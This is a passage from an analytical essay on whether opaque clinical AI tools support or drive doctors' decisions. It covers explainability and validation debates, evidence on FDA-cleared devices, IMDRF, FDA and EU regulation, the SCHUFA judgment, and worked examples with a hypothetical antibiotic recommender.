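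Durán and Jongsma reject the demand for explanations, but they accept that an output alone cannot determine what to do. The same is true of an output with a full explanation. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once in case the infection develops. Another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and both put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that physicians can be justified in trusting a result without yet being justified in acting on it.

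A clinician also has to judge whether the output fits this patient. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that doctors who prescribe lithium at least know which factors they are weighing. If a patient's age or ethnicity were very rare in the lithium trials, this critic would not prescribe it. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can make the same comparison with an opaque tool by looking at the population it was trained on. That is a good answer if the vendor publishes this information. But the doctor then learns only whether the tool suits patients of this kind, not whether its output reflects a particular fact about this one, such as the antibiotics taken abroad.

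Amann and colleagues (2020) go further and call explainability a necessary requirement for clinical decision support. They argue that doctors who forgo an available explanation lose a means of catching misclassified patients. However, they say that performance is sufficient where no explanation is possible. This is a large exception, because the tools in dispute are the ones nobody can explain. Their position is stricter than this exception suggests only because they think current methods can already identify the main features behind most models' outputs.

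### Decisions that patients share

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that patients need reasons too. They imagine a patient, Mary, who has a poorly understood type of breast cancer. A very accurate neural network ranks her possible treatments by their likelihood of success, with surgical removal of both breasts first, far ahead of chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects of each, but not why surgery is so much more likely to work. If Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment, she will want to know why its chances are so low before she gives it up. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make an informed decision, even though the doctor has given her all of the network's output.

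Defenders of opaque tools reply that informed consent has never required doctors to explain mechanisms. Patients need to know a treatment's likely benefits and harms, which the doctor can describe. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often treat conditions whose cause they don't know. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors also diagnose some conditions by excluding the alternatives, and nobody thinks this makes consent impossible.

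The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a doctor who has reached a diagnosis by exclusion can give the patient reasons that Mary's doctor cannot. That doctor can say which other conditions they considered, which tests ruled them out and how certain the tests are. The patient can then question those reasons or ask another doctor to review them.

But Mary may only need to know why surgery is better than hormone treatment for someone like her, not how the network works. Her doctor could explain that using a study comparing women who had each treatment, without knowing how the network ranked the options. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that physicians must be able to explain the implications of the treatments, rather than the algorithm. They also blame threats to patients' autonomy on a lack of choice, and propose that tools rank several suitable treatments instead of recommending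 one. Mary's network already does this, but she still lacks a reason to prefer one treatment to another. Bjerring and Busch built her case so that no outside evidence exists, and they acknowledge that the case is extreme.

Holm therefore concludes that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a tool because it has been accurate and reliable, but that decisions the clinician and patient are supposed to share require more. For most patients, such deference is probably justified in choosing between antibiotics for a urinary infection, but Mary's choice is clearly a shared decision. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, sees the two views as closer and argues that rigorous validation can help meet the need for explanation in shared decisions.

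### What an average conceals

A tool's accuracy is an average over many patients, and the tool may be much less accurate for some of them. Suppose one patient in five has a urinary catheter, and version A is right for 90 per cent of patients without one but only 65 per cent of patients with one. Its average accuracy is 85 per cent. If the doctor is right for 80 per cent of patients in each group, the best policy is to follow the tool for patients without a catheter and ignore it for the rest.

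| Out of 1,000 patients | No catheter (800) | Catheter (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow version A every time | 720 | 130 | 850 |
| Rely on the doctor every time | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Follow version A only if there is no catheter | 720 | 160 | 880 |

The doctor gains 30 correct answers from a more detailed validation study alone, without any explanation of the tool's output. The problem of averages is therefore partly an argument for better validation. But researchers can only report results for the groups they thought to examine. If version A fails for patients whose records came from one laboratory, and nobody has checked for that, the failure will not appear in the figures.

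A tool's average accuracy does not show a clinician which individual outputs are wrong, but an explanation might. Amann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that remain after validation. Systematic errors arise when a patient differs from those in the training data, and random errors come from noise, such as mistakes in the record. They think explanations help mostly with systematic errors, because the clinician may see that the tool relied on something that makes no clinical sense. Random errors are much harder to identify and will probably go unnoticed if the clinician agrees with the tool. An explanation therefore does not guarantee that the clinician will notice when an individual output is wrong.

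### Whether software is like a drug

The comparison with drugs holds only if a tool proven in one place will work in another. Drugs usually do, because the molecule is the same everywhere and human bodies are broadly similar. A model's accuracy also depends on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describe a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

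In that case staff could at least see that something was wrong. Amann and colleagues describe a more worrying failure. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built a model that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well but performed much worse elsewhere. It had been relying on traces of the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. Amann and colleagues point out that explanation methods let developers find such faults before a tool reaches patients. This is a good reason for developers to use them, but it does not show that every doctor needs an explanation of every output. Testing the model at another hospital also revealed that something was wrong.

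Durán and Jongsma defend reliability as a basis for trust but accept that it varies between institutions. They cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Watson's recommendations matched clinical decisions in 33 per cent of cases in Denmark, and in 12 per cent of gastric cancer cases in China, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). These figures measure agreement with local doctors, who could also have been wrong, but they show that a result from one hospital may be a poor guide to a tool's performance at another.

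Software also changes in ways a drug does not. A company can retrain a model or alter its settings, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the version being tested may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Even if the software stays the same, its accuracy can drift as patients and clinical practice change.

Bjerring and Busch see another difference between opaque models and drugs with unknown mechanisms. A doctor who prescribes such a drug still knows who took part in its trials and how researchers measured its effect, and can use this to answer some of the patient's questions. An opaque model may combine hundreds of variables in a way that makes no sense to anyone. But this compares evidence about the drug with the internal workings of the model. A model's developers can also report who was in its validation study and how well the model performed, and a doctor could pass that on. If a doctor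 lacks this information because the developers didn't report it, the model's opacity is not the cause.

Defenders of validation can answer the problem of shifting accuracy by asking for local tests and continued monitoring. Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend that hospitals strictly track software versions, watch for drift and set conditions that trigger a new validation. They also suggest an AI formulary, modelled on a hospital's list of approved drugs, with local standards for admitting a tool.

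Antibiotics make this reply more convincing. These drugs' success rates do vary between hospitals and over time, because bacteria become resistant, and hospitals respond by tracking local resistance and changing which drug they recommend. But microbiologists know why an antibiotic stops working, so they know what to measure. If nobody knows what a model relies on, the hospital may not know which change in its patients or equipment will make the model fail, so it has to monitor the model's accuracy directly.

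Monitoring works better when the hospital later learns the right answer, as it often would for version A. If "need" means that the bacterium resists the narrow drug, the hospital can compare the tool's output with the culture result. But it needs a fairly large number of patients. If version A is right for 85 of the first 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 92 per cent, so the hospital could not yet be confident that the tool is more accurate than a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 patients, the interval would be about 83 to 87 per cent. It would also take roughly 1,000 patients to collect 200 with catheters, and many of those 200 would have received the wrong advice by then. Monitoring protects later patients, but a doctor deciding about a patient today still knows only the tool's average accuracy.

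### Whether software is like a guideline

Blackman and Veerapen think a clinical guideline is a better comparison for an opaque AI tool than a drug is. They report that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, which they say effectively makes guidelines black boxes. Clinicians still consult guidelines, weigh the recommendations and depart from them when a patient's circumstances call for it, and Blackman and Veerapen think clinicians can use an opaque tool the same way. They accuse critics of confusing the use of an unexplainable tool with automated decision-making, and of assuming that clinicians who use such a tool will use nothing else.

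The accusation is fair to some critics, but the comparison treats a lack of evidence and a lack of explanation as the same problem. A guideline recommendation based on opinion has weak evidence, but the doctor can read what it recommends and for which patients. If the guideline recommends a broad-spectrum antibiotic for patients who have had a resistant infection in the past year, the doctor can check the patient's record for one. Version A gives the doctor no conditions to check.

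Blackman and Veerapen also argue that an explanation would make no essential difference to a clinician choosing a treatment. If the clinician has other information, they can combine it with the unexplained output. If they have none, they could not assess the explanation anyway. The first of these points is weak, because a doctor who combines version A's output with other information risks counting the same evidence twice. A list of inputs, as in version B, would be enough to prevent that without a full explanation.

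### How much evidence there is

The strength of the Validation View depends on the quality of the validation. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and their published results for all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| With a linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
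| With results on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| With an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine had fewer than 100 participants. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, which a doctor would need to discover a weakness like the one with catheters. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

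One reason for the shortage is that most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company that shows this does not need to run a new prospective trial. The older product may itself have had little testing.

The count probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not read in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They could easily have missed a trial that university researchers ran after a device went on sale. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the figures do not show that AI devices have less evidence than others. Radiology devices made up 78 per cent of the total, and a clinician can often compare their output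 with the image, so the lack of outcome trials matters less for them than for a tool like version A.

An earlier count supports the same conclusion. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found reports of a study for 368 of them. Six of those studies were randomised trials. The median sample size, where reported, was 300.

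Good evidence is possible, however, as a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports its full results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to examine. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

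Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the standard method. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to a January 2026 ecancer report. The trial is much stronger evidence than a test of accuracy on old images, though it does not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

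It tested radiologists and software working together. The radiologists could look at the images themselves, so the result supports a tool whose output clinicians can partly check, but is weaker evidence for a tool like version A. But a radiologist could not tell from a low risk score whether a second reader would have found something. The hospital left out the second reader on the basis of trial results, and here the Validation View seems right, because an explanation of each score would have added little to those results.

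The cardiac-arrest software in Copenhagen had a less encouraging trial. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers recognise about 75 per cent of cardiac arrests. In a retrospective study, the software alone recognised more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them, and they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The paper suggests that they did not trust the software, perhaps because it gave many false alarms and no reasons for its alerts.

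Explanations might have helped, though the trial did not test any. The result is consistent with the Validation View, since a drug that worked in the laboratory but failed in a trial because patients would not take it would not pass either. But the case shows that validation in this sense requires comparing patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians do not, and that a vendor's accuracy figures are not enough.

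### Whether a justified tool is also support

Amann and colleagues' 2022 paper separates two questions that much of the debate treats as one: whether clinicians are justified in using a tool, and whether the tool supports their decisions. They suggest that patients might do better if the Copenhagen dispatchers followed the software in most cases, or even if the dispatchers had no part in the decision. Yet they deny that the software supports a decision, because a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert must choose whether to follow or reject it without an explanation. In their view, leaving out explanations means that the software drives a process it was meant to support. They therefore treat explanation as a design choice that depends on the case, and warn against laws that would require it for every tool.

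Regulators already accept that a tool can be justified without being decision support. Bjerring and Busch mention a device that the FDA authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the result. Conversely, Version C is clearly decision support because it gives the doctor evidence to weigh, but a trial might find that doctors who use it prescribe no better than before.

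This also limits what Blackman and Veerapen's main accusation can establish. They are right that an opaque tool does not automate a decision if a clinician makes the final choice, but the clinician may still contribute nothing to that choice. Durán and Jongsma give the clinician the more definite task of deciding what to do about a result that the clinician has good reason to believe. The physicians who disagreed about antibiotics for the premature baby were doing this. Neither could check the predicted risk, but each had to weigh it against the drugs' side effects.

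Version A leaves less room for such a judgement. If its "yes" means that the bacterium probably resists the narrow drug, the doctor can still consider how dangerous a few days of failed treatment would be for this patient. If "yes" means that the patient should have the broad drug, somebody has already weighed that danger against the harm of needless use, and the doctor cannot see how they weighed it. A good trial could justify a hospital telling its doctors to follow version A in either case. But the hospital would then be relying on the trial to keep patients safe, and could not also count on its doctors to notice when the tool is wrong.

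## How to tell whether a tool supports a decision or drives it

A tool supports a decision if the clinician weighs its output with other evidence, and drives the decision if its output largely settles what happens, even though a clinician formally decides. Regulators have made similar distinctions since 2014, mostly based on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A hospital that has bought a tool also needs to know what its doctors actually do after seeing the output.

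### Informing, driving, and treating or diagnosing

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where the FDA and its counterparts abroad coordinate their rules, published a risk framework in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. The framework has three levels, based on how much the software's information matters to the decision.

Software informs clinical management if its information will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It might list treatment options for a disease or gather relevant clinical information in one place. Software drives clinical management if clinicians will use its information to guide the next test or treatment. It may help them use a drug safely, predict the risk of a disease or identify early signs of one. Software treats or diagnoses if somebody will take immediate or near-term action on its information, either to treat a patient (perhaps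 through a connected device) or to diagnose or detect a disease.

The Forum combines these levels with the seriousness of the patient's situation to assign a category, and Category IV has the highest impact on patients. A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or if timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible harm.

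| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Version A probably drives management on this scale, because its output guides the choice of drug. If the urinary infection counts as serious, the tool is in category II. It would be in category III if the manufacturer intended it for patients close to septic shock. Version B falls in the same categories, because listing the inputs does not change the output's purpose. Version C is harder to place. Setting out treatment options is an example of informing, but software that informs is not supposed to lead to near-term action, and the doctor prescribes within minutes of reading the output.

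The Forum also uses "drive" in a weaker sense than the one used here. The Epic Sepsis Model looks for early signs of a dangerous condition, so it drives management on the Forum's scale even if everyone on a ward ignores its alerts. But a tool in the "informs" column could determine every decision if staff always followed its suggestions. The American Medical Association's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes* describes a letter in which the association raised another complaint, that the Forum's table does not account for whether humans can intervene in a fully autonomous system.

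In January 2025 the Forum published another document on how to characterize medical device software and its specific risks. This one also covers software built into hardware. It calls for manufacturers to describe a product in detail, including its purpose, users and place in clinical work, and to use that description to identify how the product could cause harm. It does not sort products into categories. The description is more useful to a hospital than a category number because it can show whether anyone has a chance to catch an error. But it is still the manufacturer's account of the intended use, and the 2014 categories remain influential, notably in Europe.

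### The FDA's two axes

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on August 18, 2026, covers generative AI, meaning software that produces text or other content and often accepts open-ended questions. The agency suggests judging the risk of such software on two axes: what the software does and the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

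Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis. Software can give information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke; give information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; take an action under a professional's supervision; or act autonomously. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, so autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke. Software that only gives advice can also rank high. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, well above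 advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy.

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can start with general information and drift towards instructions. The paper does not cover the three versions of the antibiotic recommender, because they are not generative, but its point about wording applies to any output. "Broad-spectrum: yes" has no verb, but it is more directive than general information because it is about one patient and one prescription.

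Users often cannot verify the output of software that measures something, processes a signal or analyses a laboratory sample. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering placing such software higher on the consequences axis, even though its output does not direct anyone. It makes sense to treat this software as riskier, but the consequences axis is an odd choice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) matches the activity axis to the probability of harm and the consequences axis to its severity, as in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Whether a clinician can check an output affects the probability that an error reaches the patient, but not how severe the harm would be. On Lenz's reading, an uncheckable output should therefore move a tool along the activity axis, towards software that acts with less oversight.

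The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt these ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper does not settle which generative functions count as medical devices or how the grid relates to the three existing US device classes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Until then, the exemption for decision support depends on four statutory criteria, one of which is whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA considers that criterion similar to its new question about whether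 users know enough to evaluate an output.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the two axes in principle but finds the line between non-directive and action-directing output unclear. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but objects that manufacturers are not told what would. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because otherwise two manufacturers might describe the same product differently.

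The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid, and to keep the grid from becoming a new, unofficial classification system. If a small difference in wording led to a much heavier regulatory burden, manufacturers would design products to fall on the lighter side of the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The worry is reasonable, though the Chamber's members would also benefit from a grid with few regulatory consequences.

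The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when it is wrong. It also asks about generalists who use software in a specialist's field. The Chamber opposes presuming that patient-facing software is riskier. It would instead consider how the output leads to clinical action, including how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. That proposal would help with hospital tools too, since even a well-qualified reviewer can do little to lower the risk if they see only version A's "yes".

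Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strongest for opaque tools, because a doctor's own evaluation of them can add little. It would not relieve a doctor of responsibility for facts that only the doctor knew, such as the antibiotics the patient took abroad.

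Stakeholders disagreed before the paper as well. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device manufacturers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

### European device law and the AI Act

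Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information used to take decisions for diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, whether the software informs those decisions or drives them. Such software is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Versions A, B and C all provide information for a decision about treatment, so all three are in at least class IIa, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by calling its product decision support.

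European guidance uses the Forum's grid to help apply the rule. In a critical situation, software that drives management is in class IIb, while software that only informs it is in class IIa. In serious and non-serious situations, both are in class IIa, so the distinction between informing and driving affects the class only in critical situations.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 to tie the class more closely to the seriousness of the patient's situation, which would let some software drop to class I. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves.

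The AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override them. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medical device software counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs an outside assessment, so a tool that dropped to class I under the new Rule 11 would generally be exempt from these duties too.

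The duties do not yet apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the starting date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed removing medical devices from the part of the Act whose requirements apply directly. Even if the duties applied, they would face Pozzi and colleagues' objection that they do not tell a clinician when to override the tool.

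### A credit score that was a decision

In a case about credit, the EU Court of Justice looked more directly at what happens after software produces its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. An applicant refused by a lender asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

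EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all applicants with low scores. The EU Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

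A vendor of clinical software could make almost the same argument as SCHUFA, and in some settings it would also fail. Suppose an outside company scores referral letters for a specialist clinic, and the clinic's staff turn away nearly every patient with a low score without seeing them. Losing access to a specialist is surely a significant effect. The staff formally make the decision, as the lender did, but a low score nearly always determines the outcome.

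The reasoning applies less well to the doctor treating a urinary infection. That doctor has examined the patient and knows things that are not in the software, whereas the lender's refusal followed the score almost automatically. The gap in protection is also narrower, because a hospital that runs a tool on its own records is usually itself responsible for that processing. The patient can therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, although it may have none to give. And the judgment concerns contracts, so applying it to treatment is an argument by analogy.

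If the analogy succeeded, the patient would have rights, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision, but this would not show that the tool is unsafe or that it is a medical device. The law is stricter for health data, and generally permits solely automated decisions only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Court's factual test is the part most worth borrowing, but agreement in "almost all cases" can mislead, because clinicians may have reached the same decision without the tool. A better measure of how strongly doctors draw on the output is how often they follow it when their own view differs. In the earlier count of 1,000 patients, the doctor and version A agreed on 710 before either could influence the other. If a hospital found its doctors prescribing in line with the tool for 71 per cent of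 patients, it would have no evidence that the tool affected their decisions. If the figure were 95 per cent, the doctors would have followed the tool in 240 of the 290 disagreements, or 83 per cent of them.

### What to ask about a tool in use

The UK's Shared CAIRE project studied how much the way a hospital uses a tool matters. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the project's six models of AI decision support, which vary in how much information and direction the tool gives. Some only bring relevant information to the clinician's attention, and some make a concrete recommendation. At the far end of the range, the AI deals with the patient outside the consulting room, and the clinician later approves or vetoes its decision. In what Lawton and colleagues identify as the usual model, the tool calculates a course of action and recommends it to a clinician,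 who talks to the patient and then decides whether to act on it. They argue that developers need not treat this model as the default.

The researchers tested the models in simulated consultations, where experienced NHS clinicians met actors playing patients and decided whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. Each clinician worked through three scenarios with three of the six models, chosen at random, using a prototype with no real AI behind it. Both clinicians and actors worried about disagreements between the tool and the clinician, and they all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that a company that adds a clinician as a final checkpoint may turn that clinician into a "liability sink", who absorbs blame for choices other people made earlier. Because the consultations were simulated, they are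 better evidence of how people react to a design than of what happens to patients.

The wording of a tool's output is the easiest thing to inspect. "Broad-spectrum: yes" leaves the doctor less to decide than "estimated chance of resistance: 30 per cent", which still requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Somebody should also ask who turned a number into an instruction. With the Epic model, it is the hospital, because its choice of alert threshold can turn a background score into a demand for action.

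A default can matter more than how a recommendation is worded. If the tool opens the order form with a broad-spectrum antibiotic already selected, a doctor who changes nothing has followed the tool. One product can also support one decision and drive another. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software's marks on suspicious areas supported the radiologists' reading, but its risk score drove the choice of whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

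It also matters whether the doctor forms a view before seeing the output. In the count of 1,000 patients, agreement between the doctor and version A was reassuring only because their answers were independent. A doctor who sees the "yes" first may never form a separate answer, and agreement is then little more evidence than the tool's output alone. In the Shared CAIRE model where the clinician approves or vetoes afterwards, a clinician who vetoes may have to retract advice the patient has already heard. But asking doctors to commit to an answer first takes time, and some will defend that answer just because they gave it.

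A check is useful only if the clinician can finish it before the decision has to be made. If the only way to assess an output takes an hour and the decision is due in five minutes, the clinician is in the same position as if no check existed.

It also matters how hard the tool is to override. Some systems accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason or a senior colleague's approval to reject it. Fear of blame also makes overriding harder, as does the extra evidence that Funer and Wiesing think a clinician often needs to disagree with the tool. A hospital may make overrides difficult on purpose because the tool had good trial results, but it has then chosen to let the tool drive the decision.

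Finally, the hospital should find out how often clinicians override the tool when they disagree with it. A rate near zero suggests the tool drives the decision, though it could also mean that clinicians have examined the outputs and found them persuasive. A high rate shows only that the tool does not drive the decision. To find out whether the overrides are good, the hospital would need to run an experiment with known errors.

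### The same output on two wards

Clinicians differ in how they use the same tool. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and physician assistants at two US hospitals about CONCERN, a system that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name, and clinicians can click to see the factors behind the colour. Some treated the colour as one data point among several, and their trust in the system did not fall when it contradicted their own impression. Others trusted the system less when the two disagreed. A physician assistant thought colleagues noticed the colour but seldom discussed it, because it did not always match the patient's condition. A nurse could imagine citing a red circle as evidence that the team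 needed to intervene.

That last use deserves some caution because CONCERN works from nurses' behaviour, such as what they write in their notes and how often they record vital signs, which changes when they are worried. A red circle may therefore partly reflect the nurses' own concern. It could help a nurse get a doctor's attention, which may be valuable, but the doctor should not count it as a second opinion. The study had only 17 participants, 14 of whom worked at one hospital, so it illustrates the range of uses but doesn't show how common each one is.

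The setting alone can substantially change a tool's role. In an invented example, two parts of the hospital use version A, and each sees 1,000 patients with urinary infections. The doctors are equally good, and the screen shows the same "Broad-spectrum: yes" or "no".

| | Day ward | Emergency department at night |
|---|---|---|
| When the output appears | After the doctor has entered a choice | Before the doctor opens the record |
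| Order form | No drug selected | Recommended drug selected |
| Time to decide | An hour | A few minutes |
| To override | One click | A written reason and a call to a senior doctor |
| Overrides | 145 | 15 |

Doctors on the day ward recorded their own choices first, so the hospital knows they disagreed with the tool 290 times. They kept their own choice in half of those cases. At night nobody recorded a prior view, so the number of disagreements is unknown. If the night doctors would have disagreed as often as the day doctors, they overrode the tool in about 5 per cent of disagreements. On that estimate, Version A largely determines the prescription at night but not on the day ward.

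Patients on the day ward are not necessarily better off than those treated at night. If the day doctors chose their 145 overrides at random, they would correct about 60 of the tool's errors and spoil about 85 of its right answers, leaving 825 patients with the right drug. The night doctors, who nearly always follow the tool, would get about 847 right. The day ward does better only if its doctors use their extra time to learn something. If 84 of their overrides corrected an error and 61 introduced one, 873 patients would get the right drug. Random overriding would not count as support whatever the result, because the doctor has not weighed the output against anything.

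### Versions A, B and C in use

Version A can support a decision on the day ward, within limits. The doctor can weigh the "yes" like a laboratory result and use the hour to look for other evidence that might settle a disagreement. In the emergency department, with the drug already selected and no time to look further, the same doctor would be approving a decision the tool had made.

Version B displays the same verdict, so its wording is just as directive, and it can be paired with the same preselected order form. But its list makes a justified override easier. A doctor who sees that the model lacked the previous hospital's cultures has a specific reason to doubt the output and can enter it in the box that asks for a reason. This helps only if the doctor reads the list. At night, version B may work exactly like version A, and a hospital that bought it for the list would need to make sure somebody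 had time to use it.

Version C gives no verdict for the order form to preselect or the doctor to override, so the doctor has to reach the conclusion. But the choice and order of the evidence can still push that conclusion one way. If last year's resistant culture is at the top of the screen and the more recent susceptible one is further down, a hurried doctor may prescribe the broad-spectrum drug without scrolling. Version C generates no override figures that could reveal this, so the hospital would have to compare what doctors prescribe when the same evidence appears in a different order.

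## The United States legal test of whether a clinician can review the basis

In the United States, whether a tool like the antibiotic recommender is legally a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis of its recommendations. Congress set this condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section excludes several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* listed five, including appointment software, wellness apps and electronic health records, and attributed the exemptions to the low risk these products pose to patients.

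Decision support comes under section 520(o)(1)(E), which has four criteria. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them.

| Criterion | What the developer must intend |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from measuring equipment |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines |
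| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition |
| 4. Review | It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about a patient |

The FDA uses the term "non-device CDS" for software that meets all four criteria. Decision support software that fails any of them is device CDS, which the agency can regulate.

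Congress also limited the exemption. Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device remains a device even if a clinician can review the basis for its output. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that a particular software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the Secretary can withdraw its exemption after notice and a comment period.

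Criterion 4 requires independent review so that professionals do not rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's current guidance, adds that they should rely on their own judgment. The word "primarily" allows some reliance, so a doctor may still give an output weight, as they would a laboratory result.

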